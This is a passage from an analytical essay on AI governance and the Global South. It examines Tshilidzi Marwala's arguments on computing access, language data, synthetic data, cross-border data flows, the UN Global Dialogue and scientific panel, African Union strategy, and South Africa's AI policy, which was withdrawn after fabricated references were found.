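The university still needs chips to run its copy. If it rents them from a foreign cloud company, it depends on that company instead, although it can move the model to another supplier. It also relies on foreign developers to keep publishing new versions. Smaller models need less hardware. Brookings gives the example of InkubaLM, a compact South African model designed for specific tasks in languages including Swahili, Hausa and isiXhosa.

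Countries can also share hardware. South Africa's Centre for High Performance Computing gives researchers across southern Africa access to its machines, and India subsidises access to a pool of about 18,000 AI chips. In September 2025 Marwala asked for shared access to computing. Shared access seems a better goal than a data centre in every country, and it makes his word "non-negotiable" too strong for a small country that trusts a larger neighbour.

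### Whose knowledge AI systems learn from

Marwala's March 2026 United Nations University article on visibility describes a feedback loop in web search. Search engines use crawlers, programs that find and fetch web pages. The web is too big to fetch in full, so crawlers prioritise sites that load fast, change often and have many links pointing to them. These sites tend to be in rich countries. A page that crawlers rarely visit appears lower in search results or not at all, so fewer people read it or link to it, and crawlers then visit it even less often. Because developers train AI on what is online and findable, the models learn less about places with poorly indexed sites.

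Marwala cites no study of the loop, and some of its steps are better supported than others. The crawling step would be easy to test by putting similar pages on servers in Lagos and Frankfurt and comparing how often crawlers visit. The link between search results and training data is weaker than he suggests, because many developers train on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages with its own crawler, rather than on Google's index. A site could do badly in one and well in the other, although both favour sites with many links.

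The evidence is strongest for the last step, from missing data to worse performance. Marwala often cites a 2018 study by Buolamwini and Gebru, who found that commercial systems for classifying faces by gender made more errors on women with darker skin. For language, researchers who record African speech describe mistranslations, poor transcription and systems that can barely process African languages in an interview published by NTU Singapore (2025).

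Marwala's remedies include having crawlers visit under-represented sites more often, building regional data centres to speed those sites up, having universities link to each other's work, and auditing how well search indexes cover different regions and languages. Universities could add the links at little cost and without anyone's permission. Search companies would have to agree to the extra crawling, and Marwala doesn't say why they would.

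None of this would help much with Ju/'Hoansi, the San language from his keynote, because a crawler can't collect pages that don't exist. Larger languages can have problems too. *African ‘clicks’ outwit artificial intelligence* (Marwala, 2018) discusses speech recognition for isiXhosa, whose clicks more than nine million people use. Collecting data for languages like these requires recording people talking.

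That work has sped up. In late 2025 a team released African Next Voices, with 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages, and Google followed in February 2026 with WAXAL, which covers 21, according to African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026). The South African part of African Next Voices, *Swivuriso* (2025), has 3,000 hours in seven languages and focuses partly on farming and health care. Together, the two collections cover at most 39 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages.

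The Gates Foundation gave African Next Voices a $2.2 million grant. If that covered most of the cost, each language cost about $120,000, and 2,000 languages at that rate would cost about $240 million. The total would probably be higher, because small languages have few speakers to record and few people trained to transcribe them. But it would still be tiny next to the $7 trillion that Brookings, citing McKinsey, says the world could spend on data centres by 2030. For a government with limited money, recording its own languages looks like a better first purchase than a data centre.

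Brookings reports that some Māori in New Zealand have refused to join projects to add their language to AI systems because they don't trust technology companies with it. They are working on a framework for governing their own data instead. Marwala treats visibility in data as something everybody lacks and wants, but the right to stay out may matter as much to some groups.

### Why synthetic data helps least where data are scarcest

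Generating synthetic data is cheaper than recording people, but as early as July 2023, Marwala called it the "option of last resort" in United Nations University's *Algorithm Bias*. A program that generates faces learns from real ones. If a collection of African faces includes nobody from a certain population, the program can produce a million more faces and still leave that population out.

Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich (2023) are more hopeful about synthetic data in *The Use of Synthetic Data to Train AI Models*. They think it can protect patients' privacy, cut costs and correct an imbalance between groups in the data. They also warn that a generator can pass on the biases of its source data, that someone may be able to work out whose records went into it, and that models trained on other models' output can gradually degrade. They recommend using real data where possible, labelling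 synthetic data and publishing measures of its quality.

Language models are reportedly less accurate in TshiVenda, a language of South Africa's far north, than in English. Synthetic TshiVenda text from such a model would contain its mistakes, and a new model trained on that text would learn them. So synthetic data works worst for the languages that most need it. It should work better where people know the underlying pattern well, as when an engineer fills a gap in river gauge readings.

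### Free data flows and data within borders

Marwala has argued both for letting data cross borders and for keeping it within a country. In *Data Is the Lifeblood of the Global Economy*, published by United Nations University in August 2023, he warned that laws against moving data abroad raise costs, partly because companies may have to build local data centres. He called for a global treaty on the free flow of data. By May 2025 he was listing lower costs and control over data within national borders as benefits of local data centres.

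Both views were already present in October 2023. *Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows* (Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich, 2023) supported "the free flow of data with trust" but also recommended that governments "promote data localization" (keeping data in the country it comes from). Under that heading, the paper mostly warns against too much localization.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. A country can build a data centre without forbidding anyone to send data abroad, and in 2025 Marwala asked for investment, not a ban. The effect on costs depends on whether companies can choose where to store their data. A company that moves its data to Nairobi because that is cheaper saves money, but one that has to keep separate servers in dozens of countries doesn't.

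Where governments do restrict transfers, the 2023 brief suggests deciding by how sensitive the data are and what people will use them for. Rainfall records can be sent to any country, but there is a stronger case for keeping bank records at home. Health records are harder to decide on. In 2025 Marwala didn't want them under foreign jurisdiction, but in 2023 he and his co-authors wanted patients to be able to take their records abroad and scientists to be able to track outbreaks across borders. A law could meet all these aims by keeping full records in the country while letting patients send their own abroad and health ministries share case counts without names.

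One of his 2023 arguments for free data flows is weaker. He wrote that a few countries, particularly the United States and China, hold most of the world's data, and that foreign companies without access to that data are at a disadvantage. But permission to move data across a border doesn't oblige anyone to share it. Under a free-flow treaty, an American company could still refuse to give its data to a Ghanaian startup, while data about Ghanaians could move freely to America. Brookings calls this kind of export, where the value ends up elsewhere, "digital extractivism". Poor countries gain most from free flows of data that the owners have already agreed to publish, such as climate records.

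In January 2024, Marwala and Passarelli proposed global rules on collecting, sharing, taxing and reusing data. They suggested that the UN use the Global Digital Compact to declare an International Decade for Data from 2025. Their precedent was the UN's decade for women, from 1976 to 1985, which they credit with helping to produce the convention on discrimination against women that 189 countries have now joined. Governments adopted the Compact in September 2024 without proclaiming the decade. Marwala and Passarelli also asked governments to collect more data about under-represented groups, which a country can start doing without a treaty.

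## What has happened where governments and the UN have acted

Marwala's complaint that a few countries write the rules was accurate when he became Rector. According to the *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven major international AI initiatives. The seven included the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, the declaration from Britain's safety summit and the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The UN's advisory body on AI made the count in 2024. The 118 countries are about three-fifths of the UN's 193 members.

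Some of the seven initiatives came from groups like the G7 and the OECD, which leave out most countries whatever the subject. Only the treaty is legally binding, so the 118 countries had not been denied a say in any law they must obey. But non-binding texts can have influence. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines AI much as the OECD does.

### The UN's Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the two bodies that the Global Digital Compact had called for, a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to inform it. The Dialogue is open to every member state and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. If all of them were UN members, 30 members did not attend, and at least 88 of the 118 countries previously counted as absent did.

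More than 3,000 people, including over 60 ministers, took part in the Dialogue, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Other counts range from 2,200 to 4,200. By any of these counts, the Dialogue included far more of the world than the seven earlier initiatives.

It has no power to make rules, however. The United Nations describes it as a forum for sharing practices and helping national approaches work together, and says plainly that it isn't a regulatory or enforcement body. Beforehand, its co-chair Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, presented it as a process that should produce tangible outcomes, as Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported. The main result was a summary by López and her Estonian co-chair. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*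 lists its four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions persist, and closing them takes sustained investment.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

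All four areas fit Marwala's views, but none comes with a sum of money, a deadline or an obligation. Civil society groups had asked for the summary to include bans on biometric mass surveillance and social scoring, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. Neither ban is among the four areas.

The agreement on human rights also looks weaker in the countries' own statements. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars in EJIL:Talk!, found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries. Japan's statement didn't mention them either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 at the UN only five months earlier. Including the Global South therefore doesn't settle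 which of its views are heard, and a country that speaks through a bloc may have to leave out some of its own views.

The scholars think commitments are most likely on universal access to AI and the ability to govern it. Such commitments would meet Marwala's demands for infrastructure and skills better than his demand for a share in writing the rules. A government could receive computing time and training and still have no influence over how an American laboratory tests its models.

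Some participants doubted that attending gave them much influence. According to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), people from civil society, universities and industry met right after the Dialogue and asked who had shaped the agenda and how affected communities could have more than a symbolic role. Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organisation in Nairobi, complained that too many of these discussions happen in Geneva, ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reported. The next session, in May 2027, will be in New York, which is also far from Nairobi.

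### The scientific panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the Secretary-General chose from more than 2,600 applicants. Roughly half come from the Global South, a far larger share than among the officers of ISO's AI committee. Eight (20%) are from African countries, slightly more than Africa's share of the world's population. The panel reviews existing research on non-military AI and reports every year, but it doesn't set rules or recommend policies.

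Even so, the United States forced a recorded vote on the appointments to the panel in February 2026 and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote.

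The panel can publish without American consent, and two of its members are American scientists serving in a personal capacity. But most of the leading developers are American, and the panel needs information about their models. The panel's members write in their first report, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026), that even government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. The cutter-chooser scheme has the same weakness, and a UN panel with no legal powers is less able than a national regulator to address it.

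The South Centre (2026), a research organisation that developing countries run together, had asked the panel to cover AI's impacts, the sharing of its benefits and its governance from their point of view. The preliminary report covers these subjects at length. It concludes that the AI divide concerns both access and the capacity to influence how AI develops, and that countries relying on foreign models may lose practical control over safeguards and over how well the models suit local needs. Marwala had drawn nearly the same distinction in his June 2026 speech on open-source AI.

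The panel also adds a safety concern to his case about language. Models are more likely to produce unsafe output in languages with little training data than in English, and their safeguards may miss local kinds of misuse. The panel's example is a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language, which an English-speaking safety team could easily fail to test for.

The panel's report is less reliable on participation. It cites UNCTAD for the claim that 118 countries "are not engaged in major AI governance discussions". UNCTAD had counted membership of seven initiatives, which is narrower than engagement in discussions, and the panel presented its report at a discussion that most of the 118 countries probably attended.

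The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. This complicates Marwala's account of North and South, because the divide in this respect is between the few countries with leading laboratories and all the others. A small European state may have more in common with Kenya than with the United States.

### Rival blocs and countries that own few machines

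The UN isn't alone in courting developing countries. In The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute describes four approaches to AI governance that were on offer at the same time in July 2026:

- The UN held its Dialogue, on the principle that every country should have a seat.
- Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body, paid for by the industry, to vet the most advanced models before release.
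- China's president, Xi Jinping, announced a Chinese-led cooperation body aimed at the Global South.
- Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chips, computing power and critical minerals, had been running since December 2025, with membership that depends on political alignment.

Schoemaker groups the two American approaches together, which leaves three models. He argues that each offers a country with few resources a choice of whose system to join, but not the option of designing something else. Europe has bargaining power because it has a large market and is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. A poor country can do little more than choose its patron. Because the blocs present this as the only choice, governments may stop looking for others. Schoemaker proposes that countries work together regionally and pool their resources.

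Countries face a less strict choice than this suggests. Attending the UN's Dialogue doesn't stop a country from joining China's new body, and a government courted by two sides can sometimes get more from each, as some non-aligned states did in the Cold War. Schoemaker's argument is strongest for chips, because a country outside Pax Silica may be unable to buy them on the same terms. Belonging to both camps will get harder if the US and China drift further apart, as the title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests they are.

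The South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA) goes further in *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), arguing that whoever owns the infrastructure sets the terms. A country can pass data protection laws and adopt an AI strategy and still have no control over the models its people use. SAIIA defines sovereignty as the ability to choose one's dependencies, and by that standard it considers the sovereignty of African and most BRICS countries "rented". Its remedy is also to pool resources.

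The EU is a counterexample to SAIIA's argument, which implies that Marwala has the order wrong and that developing countries should build first and negotiate later. The EU hosts less than a tenth of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, yet its AI Act binds American companies that sell there. Its power comes from its market of some 450 million fairly rich customers. Countries could therefore gain influence by pooling their markets as well as their machines. Pooling markets would cost them much less, although poor countries would have less revenue to withhold from companies.

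### What Marwala asks of the African Union

In 2024 the African Union (AU) adopted a Continental AI Strategy and an African Digital Compact. That December, Marwala set out in two articles what he wanted from them.

In the first, United Nations University's *Expert-Speak*, he calls for African AI standards that adapt universal principles to local conditions. He lists five principles: respect for human rights and for Africa's cultures and languages, systems whose decisions people can understand, clear responsibility for what AI does, widely shared benefits, and harmonised rules across the continent. He says the AU's two documents should supply the common standards, and the AU should align them with the Global Digital Compact and the UN's advisory body on AI. That body finished its work in 2024, so the AU could only align them with its final report.

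Marwala's article on African standards draws heavily on American, European and international organisations, and the only African standards body it mentions is South Africa's. This fits his view that countries should adapt common standards instead of inventing their own, but it leaves unclear what would be African about the result. He also doesn't say which African Union office should do the work, by when or with what money.

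The second article, Ngcaweni and Marwala's *AI’s Critical Digital Transformation Role in Public Governance* (2024), appeared in the South African newspaper Business Day. They wanted African governments to invest in digital infrastructure, form partnerships with companies and align national policies with the AU's. They thought South Africa could play a "pivotal role".

An AU strategy doesn't bind its members as a treaty would, so it depends on what each government does at home. The UN panel reports that less than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, so many governments have no policy yet to align with the AU's. South Africa, which Ngcaweni and Marwala hoped would lead, is still trying to write a national policy.

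By July 2026 Marwala was talking about law as well as standards. At a University of Johannesburg conference in the Kruger National Park, he said that law alone comes too late because it judges harm after the fact, and that governance alone "lacks teeth". He wanted governance to manage the trade-offs and law to enforce the outcome. He also warned against letting companies write the rules for AI tools meant to widen access to justice.

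He also questioned whether courts should rely on statistical systems when the law demands proof beyond reasonable doubt. That is a good reason to keep these systems away from verdicts, but it works less well for his other examples, bail and parole, where judges and boards already have to estimate what someone will do in future. A better objection to using the systems for those decisions is that their estimates may be biased or wrong.

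The most concrete proposals for African law came from Letlhokwa Mpedi, vice-chancellor of the University of Johannesburg, as the university's *Africa must shape its own AI future* reported. Mpedi wanted an AI version of the geographical indication, which reserves the name "rooibos" for tea from a particular part of South Africa. It would protect African patterns and designs from AI systems that copy them without credit or payment. But a geographical indication protects only a name, so it would not stop someone from copying a fabric pattern without using its name. Mpedi's version would have to cover the pattern itself, and a legislature would first have to decide who owns a design that several peoples in several countries have used for centuries.

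Mpedi also suggested that Africa's 1.4 billion people bargain together over the use of their data, through the AU and the continent's free trade area. That would be one way to pool markets, as the EU does.

### South Africa's Fourth Industrial Revolution and its withdrawn AI policy

Before he joined the UN, Marwala was a leading South African advocate of the "Fourth Industrial Revolution". Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, popularised the phrase in 2016 for the idea that AI, robotics and biotechnology are together changing society as deeply as steam, electricity and computers did. Ramaphosa made Marwala deputy chair of a presidential commission on the subject in 2019. Its recommendations included a national AI institute, which the communications department launched in 2022.

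In *Why There Is No Technological Revolution, Let Alone a 'Fourth Industrial Revolution'* (2023), Ian Moll, an education researcher at the University of the Witwatersrand, argues that the technologies on Schwab's list continue the digital revolution of the late twentieth century. He says a real industrial revolution would also transform work and social relations. The technical part of his argument looks much weaker now that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and the social part is harder to judge so soon. But Marwala's case for the Global South doesn't depend on this dispute, because Ghana has the same interest in how banks score its borrowers whether AI belongs to a third industrial revolution or a fourth.

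Alison Gillwald's criticism is more awkward for Marwala because he now warns Africa against importing other people's frameworks, and the Fourth Industrial Revolution was one. Gillwald, then head of the think tank Research ICT Africa, argued in *South Africa Is Caught in the Global Hype of the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2019) that the government was taking its agenda from the World Economic Forum while many South Africans still couldn't afford to get online. Marwala's later emphasis on skills, institutions and local data partly answers her objection.

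South Africa's next attempt at a national plan failed quickly. As host of the G20 in 2025, the government had argued that developing countries should help write AI rules. In 2026 its cabinet approved a Draft National AI Policy, which proposed a national AI commission and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI. Communications minister Solly Malatsi withdrew the draft weeks later, in April, because at least six of its 67 academic references were fabricated. According to SAIIA, officials had used generative AI to draft the policy and hadn't checked the output, though SAIIA thought much of the substance was sound.

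Malatsi's explanation was that "we didn't interrogate the bibliography", according to the headline of Whitehead (2026). By September the new draft was slipping to March 2027, so six bad references will have delayed the country by about 11 months.

The South African department lacked a routine for checking AI's work. Such a routine is easy to introduce, since checking references takes no data centre or AI specialists. At ten minutes each, one person could have checked all 67 in a day and a half. Rich institutions make the same mistake, so it isn't proof that African governments lack the capacity Marwala wants them to have. In 2025, for example, the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government after delivering a report with invented references. A ministry with fewer staff than South Africa's has even more reason to let AI do the drafting, and so needs the routine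 more.

Marwala also warned at the July conference that AI can produce convincing but false answers, and said that policymakers working on AI need to understand its technical limits.

South Africans still disagree about whether they need new AI rules. de Vos (2026), in *Regulating AI*, argues that existing laws are enough, and that the country needs the evidence to apply them when AI causes harm. Olorunju (2026), in *Why South Africa needs a constitutional approach to AI regulation*, replies in effect that waiting has already exposed people to bias, deepfakes and data theft, and wants a unified approach based on the constitution. Either approach needs people who can work out what an AI system did, because a court can't apply any law, old or new, to a biased credit model unless somebody can show that the model was biased.

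### Paying for capacity

At the Geneva Dialogue, Urvashi Aneja of the Indian research studio Digital Futures Lab called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed AI divides, ITU reported. Developing countries want help with evaluating models, reporting incidents and setting standards for what governments buy. These activities cost less than data centres but still require paid staff.

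By July 2026, the UN process had produced little on funding beyond agreement that it was needed. The Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI, which the scientific panel still described that month as a proposal that "may help". The co-chairs called investment essential but made no pledge, and the financing gap was among the complaints after the Dialogue.

UNCTAD suggests a shared computing facility modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and a hub to coordinate technical help. Marwala has also asked for shared computing. CERN's members pay according to the size of their economies, but each has one vote in its council. An AI facility with the same rules would give a poor country a say in how to use the machines, which renting them from a cloud company wouldn't. However, CERN's members are mostly rich, and a facility whose members are mostly poor would need outside donors,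 who might want more than one vote each.

Marwala also wants Africa to use institutions like UNU, which plans to build capacity through the Bologna institute and a Global AI Network that links it with outside organisations. A better measure of either than enrolment would be how many of the people they train are working for a regulator or a public research institute at home five years later. UNCTAD notes that skilled workers usually move from developing countries to developed ones, and training good engineers who then emigrate would widen the gap in capacity between the two.

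Training AI specialists may also be less urgent than hiring nurses. The UN panel reports that AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and has saved the sight of thousands. It worked because India already had a care network that made sure patients got follow-up treatment, without which they would have been diagnosed but still gone blind.
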